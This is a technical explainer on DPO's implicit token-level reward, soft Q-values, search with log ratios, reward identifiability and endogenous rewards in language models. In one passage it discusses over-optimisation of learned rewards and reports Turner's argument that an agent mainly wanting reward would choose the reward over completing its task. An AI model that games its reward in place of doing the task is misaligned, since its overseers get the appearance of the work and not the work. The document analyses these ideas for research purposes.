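The first two terms on the right are the Q-value without the reference model's term. Subtracting the value of the current state turns a Q-value into an advantage, so the log ratio measures how much better the policy's prospects are after this token than before it. Unlike an ordinary advantage, which averages to zero over the policy's own choices, this one averages to the KL penalty at that step.

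People often call this quantity a token-level reward. That is correct in the sense of Theorem 1, because training on it would produce the same policy, but it is not the reward the token received, as the two-token example showed.

The advantage may well be more useful than the raw reward for finding the source of a fault. If a grader scores only finished answers, the raw reward is zero everywhere except at the end token. In an encouraging example, Rafailov and colleagues inserted errors into a summary and could locate them using the log ratios. But an advantage depends on what the policy would do next, so a token can score badly just because this particular model tends to continue badly from it.

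The equation also implies that a DPO model is always the soft-optimal policy for its own implicit reward, and training changes that reward. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the reward is fixed and the policy may not be optimal for it. A DPO model's implicit reward can still fail to match what people wanted. Rafailov and colleagues accordingly say that DPO doesn't train a policy to maximise reward, and they leave open whether it works better than learning a reward first and optimising it afterwards.

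Several training methods now rely on this interpretation. *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* (2025) defines its advantage function as the log ratio of a DPO model. In *2D-DPO*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 score each sentence of a response and used the scores to weight the log ratios of its tokens. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 30.3% on the Arena-Hard benchmark, against 29.4% with ordinary DPO. The difference is well within the margin of error, so it is weak evidence that the token-level view helps in training.

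### Why searching for likely text is searching for reward

Some systems improve a model's output by exploring several continuations and keeping the best. To judge an unfinished response, they usually need a separately trained value function. The token-level derivation suggests that a DPO model can do without one. Suppose a search looks at the next $K+1$ tokens and scores each candidate by its rewards, the reference model's log-probabilities and the soft value of the state it reaches. Substituting the equation for the log ratio makes the soft values cancel again:

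$$\sum_{t=0}^{K}\Big(r(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\Big) + V(s_{K+1}) = V(s_0) + \beta \sum_{t=0}^{K} \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Every candidate starts from the same state, so $V(s_0)$ does not affect the ranking. The candidate with the highest score is therefore the most likely one under the trained model. In the two-token example, AA has a reward of 2 and a reference log-probability of −1.386. Its score is 0.614, the highest of the four, and it is also the most likely response.

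The score in this search includes the reference model's log-probability as well as the reward, so the search can favor a response with a lower reward, as *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2025) explains. Suppose one response has a reward 0.5 higher than another and $\beta$ is 0.1. The optimal policy will still prefer the lower-reward response if the reference model considers it more than 148 times as likely. Ratios of that size are easy to reach in long texts. This can happen even when the reward is perfect, so it is not reward hacking.

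Search also leaves out the entropy bonus. The policy that maximises the full KL objective samples its responses and produces AA 53% of the time, while a search for the most likely response always produces AA.

Search can instead use the log ratio, which subtracts the reference model's log probability from the trained model's. *TreeBoN* (2024) does this in one version of its tree search, scoring each unfinished response by the sum of its tokens' log ratios. In theory, $\beta$ times that sum is the reward so far plus the change in soft value since the prompt, so it is a sensible score for an unfinished response.

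### The beam-search test

Rafailov and colleagues tested the idea with beam search, a standard method for finding likely text. A search with five beams extends five partial responses at each step and keeps the five most likely results. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on the Reddit TL;DR data at three values of $\beta$. They then had GPT-4 compare the model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the human-preferred summaries in the dataset.

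Using five beams instead of one raised the win rate by 10–15% and took a one-line change to the code. The paper describes this gain as comparable to published gains from search with a trained value function. With 256 posts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 3 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real. Beyond five beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 is known to favour long answers.

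The paper interprets the decline as over-optimisation of the learned reward. The implicit reward is only an estimate of what people like, and a wider search has more chances to find text that the estimate overrates. If the estimate scores long summaries too highly, a wide search will return them.

The experiment measures whether likelihood and reward-plus-reference scores are a good guide to quality, though the most likely text might also be poor for other reasons. It cannot confirm the underlying equation, because if $r$ is the model's own implicit reward, the two scores rank responses identically however badly training went.

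*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of text generation methods, reports that Koehn and Knowles found in 2017 that wide beams make machine translation worse. Those systems had no preference training, so a decline in quality at large widths is not evidence of a faulty learned reward. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) argues that noise in the training data alone could explain such failures, including in models trained on human feedback. Suppose 1% of the examples for some prompt have the same useless response, while the other 99% are spread evenly over a million good ones. Sampling from a model that learned these proportions perfectly would produce a good response 99% of the time, but the model's single most likely response would be the useless one.

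The length of the summaries fits this explanation less well. Wide beams in translation favour short outputs, because each additional token can only lower the probability of the whole. Pythia's summaries grew longer, which suggests that something else was involved, and a learned preference for length is a reasonable candidate. Repetition could also have contributed, because each repeated token is nearly certain and so barely lowers the total probability. Many programs also divide the log-probability by the length to counter the bias towards short text, which could favour long summaries even if the reward had no fault. Beam search would then no longer correspond to a search for high reward, since the soft values cancel only in the undivided sum.

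Running the same search on the reference model would help to separate these explanations. If its summaries also became long and poor, preference training would not be the cause. The published test covered only the DPO models. Tracking the log ratio as the beam widens would also help. If over-optimisation is the cause, the ratio should keep rising while the judged quality falls.

### Later tests of wider search

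Later experiments have not reproduced the large gain from five beams. Berdoz and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter Llama models with DPO on three preference datasets, then ran standard beam search on them. Adding beams improved the scores from a separate reward model little or not at all.

They had more success with the log ratio. Their method considers only tokens that are at least a tenth as likely as the DPO model's most likely token, and picks the one with the highest log ratio. In a study, 40 human raters preferred its responses to those from always picking the DPO model's most likely token in 58.7% of comparisons. This fits the theory, in which the log ratio isolates the part of the score that comes from reward. But when they combined log ratios with beam search, quality fell quickly as they added beams, unless they turned the method off wherever the next token was easy to predict.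 Log ratios, too, are unreliable enough that a wide search can select poor responses whose scores are mistakenly high.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, offer a general account of why this happens. Suppose a search chooses between one correct candidate and $n-1$ wrong ones, and its scores contain random errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best-scoring wrong candidate is likely to be one that the errors flatter, and its expected advantage from luck grows roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$. If the correct candidate is truly better by $\Delta$, the search should help only up to about

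$$\hat{n} = 1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

candidates. That is between two and three candidates when $\Delta$ equals $\sigma$, and about 91 when $\Delta$ is three times $\sigma$. The formula is deliberately pessimistic, because real searches often have several correct candidates and keep more than one.

The study tested this on 5,975 reasoning questions with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using beams made of whole reasoning steps. When each model ranked the steps by its own perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the model, averaged per token, going from one beam to four left Qwen's accuracy flat and lowered Llama's by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9. Llama's results varied considerably between runs. When a reward model trained to check reasoning steps ranked them instead, accuracy improved for all three models, by 3.4 to 8.9 points. Perplexity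 averages over length, so this is not quite the search in the equation above, and the study did not test DPO in particular.

Dalal and colleagues also cite a 2025 result that is closer to the original claim. Luo and colleagues found that implicit Q-functions learned during fine-tuning are over-optimistic, and that this makes beam search worse. Their result supports the over-optimisation reading of the Pythia experiment. But the same selection effect arises with any noisy score, including the likelihoods of a model not trained on human preferences, so the decline beyond five beams does not by itself show that DPO had learned a faulty reward.

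## Which rewards can be recovered from logits, and which cannot?

If a model is soft-optimal, its probabilities determine the difference in reward between any two finished responses to the same prompt, up to an unknown scale. They do not determine the reward of almost any individual token, or how the rewards of responses to different prompts compare, because many different rewards produce exactly the same probabilities.

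### What the probabilities leave open

In the two-token example, $\beta$ is 1, so a soft-optimal model's logits can equal its soft Q-values. After the prefix A, the soft Q-values are 1.307 for another A and −0.693 for B. Suppose a second model is identical except that both logits after this prefix are 5 higher, at 6.307 and 4.307. Each response has the same probability under both models, because token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

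We compute rewards from logits with the inverse soft Bellman operator, the rearranged Bellman equation from the previous section. It subtracts the reference model's term and the soft value of the next state from a token's soft Q-value. In the second model, the soft value after A is 6.434 instead of 1.434. The reward for opening with A therefore falls from 0 to −5, while the rewards for the tokens that follow it rise from 2 to 7 and from 0 to 5. The total reward is still 2 for AA and 0 for AB. This change in rewards is potential-based shaping, with a potential of −5 in the state after A.

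At the start of a response, there is no earlier token whose reward can offset the change. Adding 5 to both logits for the first token raises the total reward of all four responses by 5 and leaves their probabilities the same. We therefore know the total rewards only up to a constant shared by all responses to the same prompt.

The scale of the rewards is also unknown. If the developer trained with $\beta = 0.1$, the same probabilities come from rewards a tenth as large: 0.2 for AA, 0 for AB, and 0.1 for BA and BB. An auditor who knows $\beta$ can work out the scale, but not from the logits alone.

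An auditor without the reference model can recover only the sum of the reward and $\beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ from the probabilities. Suppose again that the reference model opens with A 10% of the time. The soft-optimal policy then produces BA more than three times as often as AA, even though AA's reward is 1 unit higher. An auditor who ignored the reference model would conclude that BA's reward is 1.2 units higher than AA's.

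### What survives

If we subtract the total rewards of two finished responses to the same prompt, the soft value of the prompt cancels, as it did in the DPO loss:

$$R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2) = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right]$$

Every reward that fits the policy gives this same difference. Even without knowing $\beta$, we can compare differences. For example, AA's lead over AB is twice its lead over BA.

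Soft values do not cancel when comparing responses to two different prompts, because each prompt has its own. A developer could add 100 to the reward for every response to a medical question without changing the soft-optimal policy. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the logits whether a good medical answer has a higher reward than a good cooking answer. The auditor can still tell whether a refusal or a helpful answer to a particular medical question has the higher reward, and by how much. If the developer used the same $\beta$ throughout, the auditor can also compare that gap with the gap for a cooking question.

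For single tokens, logits determine the difference in reward only between tokens that both end the response from the same state. In both models above, for example, the reward after A is 2 higher for a second token A than for B. Such pairs are rare in a real language model, because a response usually ends only with the end token. Li and colleagues, who compute token rewards from the logits of a single model, accept that nobody could approximate the true reward even with full knowledge of the policy. They therefore give an error guarantee only for comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

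This limits what we can learn about goals from a token's log ratio. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, points out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. Suppose the tokens of "Let me check the source" have high log ratios. Checking may have been rewarded directly, or it may have led to correct answers that were rewarded. An auditor could investigate by comparing two finished responses that give the same wrong answer, only one of which includes the check. A difference in their total rewards cannot be due to correctness.

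### What the theorems prove

Developers sometimes add extra rewards to speed up learning, such as a bonus for progress towards a goal. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that potential-based shaping is safe in every environment, while any other change, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, can make the agent behave suboptimally in some environment. In the two-token example, a bonus of 0.5 for opening with A raises the probability of A from 0.607 to 0.718. Subtracting the same 0.5 at the next token returns the probability to 0.607.

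This result depends on considering every possible environment. In a single environment, an agent with no entropy or KL term would always choose AA, which reveals only that the reward puts AA first. A soft-optimal policy's probabilities also show how far ahead AA is.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit such a policy. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and choose any number $v(s)$ for each state. They proved that exactly one reward makes the policy soft-optimal with $v$ as its soft value. Their formula has an entropy bonus, a discount factor and random transitions. For a language model with a KL penalty and no discounting, it becomes

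$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} - v(s') + v(s)$$

where $v$ is zero once the response has ended. Different choices of $v$ give different rewards for the same policy:

| Reward | $v$ at start, after A, after B | A first | B first | A after A | B after A | Either after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.240, 1.434, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 added to logits after A | 1.240, 6.434, 1 | −5 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
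| 5 added to logits at start | 6.240, 1.434, 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B paid immediately | 1.240, 1.434, 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Log ratios | 0, 0, 0 | 0.194 | −0.240 | 0.566 | −1.434 | 0 |

The policy therefore cannot show whether the developer paid for each token or only for the finished response.

The choice of $v$ also affects whether the policy appears to plan. Under the original reward, the first token has zero reward, so the policy chooses it based only on what comes next. If the log ratios are the reward, every soft value is zero and the policy gains nothing by looking ahead. The same probabilities are therefore optimal for an agent that plans under the original reward and for one that considers only the next token under the log-ratio reward. Cao and colleagues observe that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly assume a short-sighted agent, and their theorem explains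 why those methods can still fit the observed behaviour.

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. This leaves one number free per state. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the policy supplies 49,999 of the 50,000 numbers needed in each state. The missing number determines how the reward is split between this step and the previous one.

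In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) extend the analysis to other kinds of data. For soft-optimal policies, they find one ambiguity besides shaping. When the reward depends on a random next state, the policy depends only on the average reward over the possible next states.

This makes no difference while a language model is writing, because each token leads to exactly one state, but it matters when the model uses tools. Suppose a web search returns one of two pages, each with probability one half. We could add 5 to the reward of every ending that follows one page and subtract 5 from every ending that follows the other. The average value of searching would stay the same, and so would the policy. We can therefore use the logits to compare the rewards of two endings only if they follow the same page,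 even when they share a prompt.

### Can other evidence settle the reward?

Cao and colleagues show that a second agent can resolve the ambiguity if it has the same reward but a different discount factor or different transition probabilities. Under a technical condition, the two policies together determine the reward up to a single constant. The method works because subtracting one agent's log-probabilities from the other's cancels the reward and leaves linear equations for the soft values.

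In the two-token example, suppose a developer trains a second model with a discount factor of 0.5, which halves the weight of everything after the first token. If all the reward comes at the end, this model opens with A 55% of the time. If the developer gives a reward of 1 for B immediately, the model opens with A 43% of the time. The undiscounted model opens with A 61% of the time in both cases, so we need the second model to tell when the developer rewards B.

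Some ambiguity would remain even then, because subtracting 5 from the reward for both first tokens and adding 5 to the reward for every second token would not change either model's behavior. The example does not meet the technical condition. In practice, training the second model also requires the original reward, so anyone able to train it would not need to infer that reward.

New environments are equally hard to obtain. A new prompt is only another starting point in the same decision process, so it doesn't count as a new environment. The theorem requires a change in the consequences of the agent's actions and an agent that is optimal after the change. A frozen model can't be assumed optimal in an altered environment, because it has not adapted to it. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that if an observer can choose any environment, the number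 needed grows only as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$ for $d$ states and an error of $\varepsilon$. For a language model, however, each new environment would require another round of training on the hidden reward.

Cao and colleagues also consider assumptions that might identify the reward within a single environment. One is that the reward does not change over time. This does not help with a language model, which never returns to its prompt, because adding the same constant to the reward for every action in a starting state that is never revisited affects no decision. Another assumption is that the reward depends only on the current state and not on the action. This works only if a chain of links connects all the states, where two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. In text generation, two texts are linked only if they differ in just the last token, so most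 pairs of texts have no chain between them.

The tree structure of text ensures that each set of Q-values corresponds to exactly one reward, but it also prevents these methods from determining which set of Q-values is correct.

Asking people to make other kinds of comparisons looks more promising. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between fragments of any length would determine the reward completely, provided that people judge each fragment by the reward it has earned so far and follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. In the example, people would be indifferent between fragments A and B under the original reward, but would prefer B 73% of the time if the developer rewarded B immediately. Comparing complete responses to different prompts would determine the prompt constants but not the rewards of individual tokens. These results assume unlimited data and concern the reward behind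 people's judgements, which may differ from the one behind a model's policy.

The ambiguity doesn't matter for some uses. Skalse and colleagues advise checking whether all the rewards that fit the data would lead to the same result in the intended use. A developer who trains a new model on complete responses will get the same policy from any reward in the table above. If the developer instead stops every response after one token, the choice of reward matters, because the original reward gives the model no reason to prefer either token, while the reward computed from the logits raised by 5 after A gives it −5 for choosing A.

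### Is it empty to say that a model maximises a reward?

Rafailov and colleagues claim that any language model's logits are optimal soft Q-values for some reward. One objection is that no logits could count as evidence against this claim, because the theorem of Cao and colleagues supplies a reward for any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and a softmax always does. If we take the log ratios as the reward, the explanation is plainly circular, because the reward that is supposed to explain why the model makes a token more likely is computed from the model's own probabilities.

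The objection is right that the bare claim predicts nothing. A claim about a particular reward can still make predictions if the reward is much simpler than the policy. Consider responses of ten tokens, each A or B, with a reference model that gives both equal probability. A policy must specify the probability of A in 1,023 states. Suppose someone proposes that the reward is one point for each A and $\beta$ is 1. Then the probability of A should be 0.731 in every state, and a different value in any one state would refute the proposal.

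MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this kind of success into a number. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares the predictions of a proposed reward with random guessing:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_R(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_{\beta}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{k}\right)\right]$$

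Here $\pi_\beta$ is the soft-optimal policy for the reward $R$ with an entropy bonus of strength $\beta$, and $k$ is the number of available actions. In one example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the highest possible score with two actions. Trying every value of $\beta$ also makes the score independent of the reward's scale, so doubling the reward doesn't change the score.

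In the two-token example, the original reward predicts the policy perfectly and scores 0.22. A reward of one point for each A scores only 0.12, so we can use the measure to detect a wrong hypothesis. But the log ratios also score 0.22, because they were calculated from the policy we are using them to explain.

When the reward is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search for the best one within a chosen class. If that class contained every possible token reward, every policy would have a reward that fit it perfectly, and the score would measure only how far the policy was from random. Researchers must therefore restrict the class, ideally before looking at the logits. Random guessing is also too weak a baseline for language models, because a model can beat it just by spelling words correctly. The reference model would be a better baseline.

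*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises this definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That conclusion has some support, because two researchers who choose different classes can give the same model different scores. But they can still agree on how well a particular reward predicts a particular set of responses.

A reward also does more than redescribe observed behaviour if it predicts behaviour that was not used to infer it. A table of token rewards has no entries for a new prompt, so it cannot make such predictions there, but a general rule such as "each additional sentence earns 0.2" can. Ziebart and colleagues tested their account of taxi drivers this way, estimating what the drivers cared about from some trips and then predicting others.

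Predicting the effect of retraining is a harder test of a recovered reward. Cao and colleagues mention the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so past patterns alone are a poor guide to a new policy's effects. In the two-token example, suppose a developer halves $\beta$ to 0.5 and retrains the model. Under the original reward, the share of AA should rise from 53% to 78%. Someone who treated the logits only as probabilities might try to imitate this by sampling the old model at a temperature of 0.5, but that produces AA only 69% of the time. Lowering the temperature sharpens each choice separately, whereas the retrained model also opens with A more often because it chooses better after A. Every reward in the table predicts the same 78%, so the ambiguity about single tokens does not weaken this test.

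The prediction assumes that training produces a soft-optimal policy. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues against this kind of assumption. The essay mainly concerns policy gradient methods such as PPO, and describes reward as making certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The theorems that guarantee an optimal policy typically require the agent to explore far more than any real system does. Turner also argues that reward will probably not be a trained agent's main goal, although the agent may care about it to a lesser degree. If an agent that mainly wanted reward could either get the reward or complete the task, but not both, it would reliably choose the reward.

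Turner's argument is consistent with the mathematics of soft Q-values, since a policy can be optimal for a reward that nothing inside the network represents, let alone values. But it undermines the step from "these logits are soft Q-values for this reward" to "this model wants this reward". The essay cites reward shaping as a counterexample to the idea that rewards express what is ultimately desirable. Turner acknowledges not having analysed what changes when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model, which is the case that matters here.

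In Turner's example, an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, which is always the only red object in training. Training then favours seeking red objects as strongly as seeking the goal, so a reward for reaching either one fits the agent's behaviour. With a language model, an auditor can write prompts on which two such rewards favour different responses, and compare the probabilities of those responses. The result would show which reward better describes the model's behaviour on those prompts, but not which one the developer used.

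## Does a model trained only to predict text contain a reward?

DPO needs people to compare responses before it can produce a reward. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li and colleagues argue that these comparisons are unnecessary because every language model already contains a good reward model, learned through next-token prediction. They call it the endogenous reward and compute it from the logits of a single model, with no reference model. The derivation is correct, but over a whole response the reward is little more than the log-probability of the text, so it is useful only to the extent that likely text is also good.

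### Imitation as a search for a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is usually slow, because testing each candidate reward means finding the best policy for it.

*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) adjusts only the soft Q-values and derives both the policy and the reward from them. The softmax of the Q-values gives the policy, and the inverse soft Bellman operator gives the reward. On Atari games and other standard tests, the method needed far less interaction with the environment than earlier methods, and the rewards it recovered correlated strongly with the true ones.

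To apply this to text, treat the people who wrote the training data as the experts and each token as an action. We want a reward under which the writers outscore the best rival policy by as much as possible, where the rival also receives the entropy bonus. The best rival's score is the soft value at the start, so the problem is

$$\max_r \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{writers}}\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - V(s_0)\right]$$

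There is no reference model here, so the operator that turns Q-values into rewards is simply

$$r(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1}), \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\beta\big)$$

(In some of their equations, Li and colleagues print the division by the temperature outside the exponential. Their definition of the soft value has it inside, which is correct.) If we substitute this reward into the objective, the soft values shift along by one step:

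$$\sum_t \big(Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big) - V(s_0) = \sum_t \big(Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big) = \beta \sum_t \log \pi_Q(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi_Q$ is the softmax of $Q/\beta$. The right-hand side is $\beta$ times the log-probability of the text, which next-token training maximises. So when $\beta = 1$, the logits of a model that has reached the lowest possible loss are Q-values that solve the inverse reinforcement learning problem.

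The model's logits are not the only solution. Garg and colleagues prove that the reward is unique only if the objective also includes a suitable penalty on large rewards, such as a squared penalty. Li and colleagues have to drop this penalty to get the next-token loss. Without it, any logits that give the same probabilities solve the problem equally well, so the ambiguity from shaping remains.

The result also describes an ideal that no useful model reaches. Most long passages occur only once in a training set, so the exact maximiser would give all its probability to the one token that followed each passage. It would have memorised the data, and its reward for any other continuation would be minus infinity. Real models are useful because they fit the data less exactly and generalise.

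### The reward of a whole response

Writing the Q-value as $V(s_t) + \beta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ gives the endogenous reward of a single token:

$$\hat r(s_t,a_t) = \beta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1})$$

In the four-word example with $\beta$ at 1, the logit of "all" after "So long and thanks for" is 1.2. If the soft value after "all" is 3, the reward for "all" is 1.2 − 3 = −1.8. We get the same number by adding the log-probability of "all", −0.81, to the soft value before it, 2.01, and subtracting 3.

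Over a complete response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the intermediate soft values cancel:

$$\hat R(x,y) = \beta \log \pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to the prompt, so of two responses, the one the model is more likely to write has the higher endogenous reward. Li and colleagues also say that a response that is frequent in the training data gets a higher reward.

They also show that an existing method, the generative verifier, is a special case. It prompts a model to judge whether an answer to a question is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. That score is the endogenous reward of a one-token response, apart from the logarithm and a constant that depends on the prompt. So one model supplies at least two rewards for the same answer, one from the probability that it writes the answer and one from the probability that it judges the answer correct,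 and the theory does not guarantee that the two agree.

### What the writers must have been like

Li and colleagues prove that the endogenous reward predicts preferences well if the model predicts text well. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest gap, over all tokens and contexts, between the log-probability under the model and under the writers, and let $H$ be the length of a response. If people choose between responses according to the Bradley–Terry model, then the predicted probability that they prefer one response to another is wrong by at most

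$$\frac{\beta H \varepsilon}{2}$$

The bound holds because each response's log-probability is off by at most $H\varepsilon$, so the difference between two responses is off by at most $2H\varepsilon$, and the curve that turns score differences into choice probabilities has a slope of at most one quarter. For responses of 500 tokens with $\beta$ at 1, keeping the error below 10 percentage points requires an $\varepsilon$ of at most 0.0004. A real model is unlikely to come close to this, because $\varepsilon$ is the worst case over all tokens, including ones people almost never write.

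The theorem also assumes that the writers were soft-optimal for the true reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, states this as the assumption that the training data are near-optimal expert demonstrations. How strong the assumption is depends on what "true reward" means. If it can mean any reward, the assumption rules out almost nothing, since Cao and colleagues proved that every policy with positive probabilities is soft-optimal for some reward. The theorem then implies only that a good model of people's writing predicts well what people are likely to write.

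If the true reward means quality, the assumption is a strong claim about how people write. With $\beta = 1$, they must write a response that is one unit better $e \approx 2.7$ times as often. This is more plausible for carefully chosen demonstrations than for the web. Suppose 60% of the answers on a forum to a question about Australia's capital are "Sydney" and 40% are "Canberra". A perfect model of that forum would give "Sydney" a reward about 0.41 units higher than "Canberra".

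The reward can favour a wrong answer even when most people are right, because it applies to exact wordings. If 70% of writers give the correct answer, spread evenly over ten phrasings, each phrasing has a probability of 7%. If the other 30% give a wrong answer, split evenly between two phrasings, each has a probability of 15% and therefore a higher reward.

The same effect lowers the log-probability of long responses. If each token typically has a probability of one half, a 50-token response has a log-probability of −35 and a 200-token response has one of −139. Readers may well prefer the longer response. Its probability is low because so many other 200-token responses are possible.

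Still, in mathematics, an answer's frequency is often a reasonable guide to whether it is correct. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 solutions to each problem from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The most frequent answers were mostly correct, the rarest were mostly wrong, and those in between were unpredictable. This method counts together all solutions that reach the same answer, so differences in wording don't affect it as they do the endogenous reward.

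### Picking the better of two responses

Li and colleagues tested the reward on RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is better. The better response has the more elaborate style in the easy pairs and the less elaborate style in the hard pairs. They took the logits from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model the generative verifier in the table uses. Skywork, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, had the best average of the four trained reward models they list. The figures are percentages of pairs judged correctly, and the average is over the three levels of difficulty.

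| Pairs | Endogenous reward | Generative verifier | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 84.7 | 60.1 | 69.5 |
| Maths | 56.7 | 58.5 | 60.6 |
| Code | 53.2 | 36.8 | 54.5 |
| Safety | 91.2 | 86.4 | 95.7 |
| Easy | 86.9 | 70.7 | 89.0 |
| Normal | 74.4 | 65.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard | 49.4 | 57.8 | 46.6 |
| Average | 70.2 | 64.6 | 70.1 |

It is impressive that the endogenous reward matches Skywork, a trained reward model, without any further training, though its average lead of 0.1 points is too small to matter. On hard pairs, neither does better than guessing, which would get half of them right. The endogenous reward is also only a little better than guessing on maths and code. On maths and on hard pairs, asking the same model whether the answer was good worked better than measuring how likely the model was to write it.

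Instructions change the reward considerably. In a test on responses written for different professional fields, with a system prompt for academic users, the endogenous reward was higher for the intended response in 77% of academic pairs. With a prompt for literature and art, this fell to 32% of the same pairs. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage, since a user can adjust the reward by rewording the prompt. It also means that any claim about the reward inside a model must specify the prompt.

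These results don't settle whether text prediction alone produces a reward, partly because of the choice of model. Qwen's developers had already trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on preferences, with DPO and then reinforcement learning, so its logits reflect more than imitation. That training may account for much of the RM-Bench result.

The other is that the experiments used a different score from the one in the theorem. Li and colleagues gave later tokens less weight. On RM-Bench, the weight fell by 7% with each token until it reached a floor of 3%, after about 50 tokens. This eases the penalty on length, but the soft values no longer cancel. Adding 5 to every logit for the second token would leave all the model's probabilities unchanged but lower the response's score by 0.35. The tested score therefore depends partly on the level of the logits, which training never determined. That level may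 still carry useful information, but the proof gives no reason to expect it to.

### Training a model on its own reward

Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning removes the compounding errors of imitation, in which a small mistake can put the imitator in a situation the experts never faced, where it makes more mistakes. Their second theorem assumes that each token's reward lies between 0 and 1, and bounds how far a policy's total reward can fall below the writers'. The bound grows as $H^2\varepsilon$ for the original model, but only as $H\varepsilon$ for a policy that maximises the endogenous reward.

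Both results are upper bounds on the shortfall, so the retrained policy's smaller bound does not show that it performs better than the original model. The original model's bound is also looser than it needs to be. If every log-probability is within $\varepsilon$ of the writers', the KL divergence at each token is at most $\varepsilon^2/2$, and a standard inequality then bounds the original model's shortfall by $H^{1.5}\varepsilon/2$. For 500 tokens and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, this bound is 5.6, compared with 177 in the paper's proof. The retrained policy's bound is 1 (with $\beta$ at 1), so most of its apparent advantage comes from the looseness of the paper's bound for the original model.

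The retrained policy can earn more reward than the original model even when the original has no errors to correct. The theorem defines the retrained policy as the one that maximises reward with no entropy term, so it always gives the most probable response. In the two-token example, a perfect imitator of the soft-optimal policy earns 1.46 on average, while a policy that always writes AA earns 2. The gain comes from giving up variety, and searching for the most likely response would produce the same gain. If the entropy term is kept at strength $\beta$, retraining changes nothing, because the original model is already soft-optimal for its own reward.

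A KL penalty towards the original model gives something in between. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best policy raises each response's original probability to the power $1 + \beta/\lambda$ and rescales. Li and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01. With $\beta$ at 1, the power is 101, so a response that was 10% more likely than another becomes about 15,000 times as likely. The real run discounted the rewards and stopped long before reaching that optimum, but training still pushes the model towards the most probable text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this makes wrong or biased text more common where the model already favours it. They also note that the process works only once, since the new policy is already optimal for the reward.

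They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems, using its own frozen logits as the reward. Its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The gains ranged from 1.4 points on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, to 10.7 on Minerva, a set of science and maths problems. On MATH-500, its score rose from 63.0 to 67.4.

### Random rewards work too

The same model improves with rewards that contain no information. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, including a coin toss for each response. The coin toss raised the model's MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, from 49.4 to 70.8. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding certain wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

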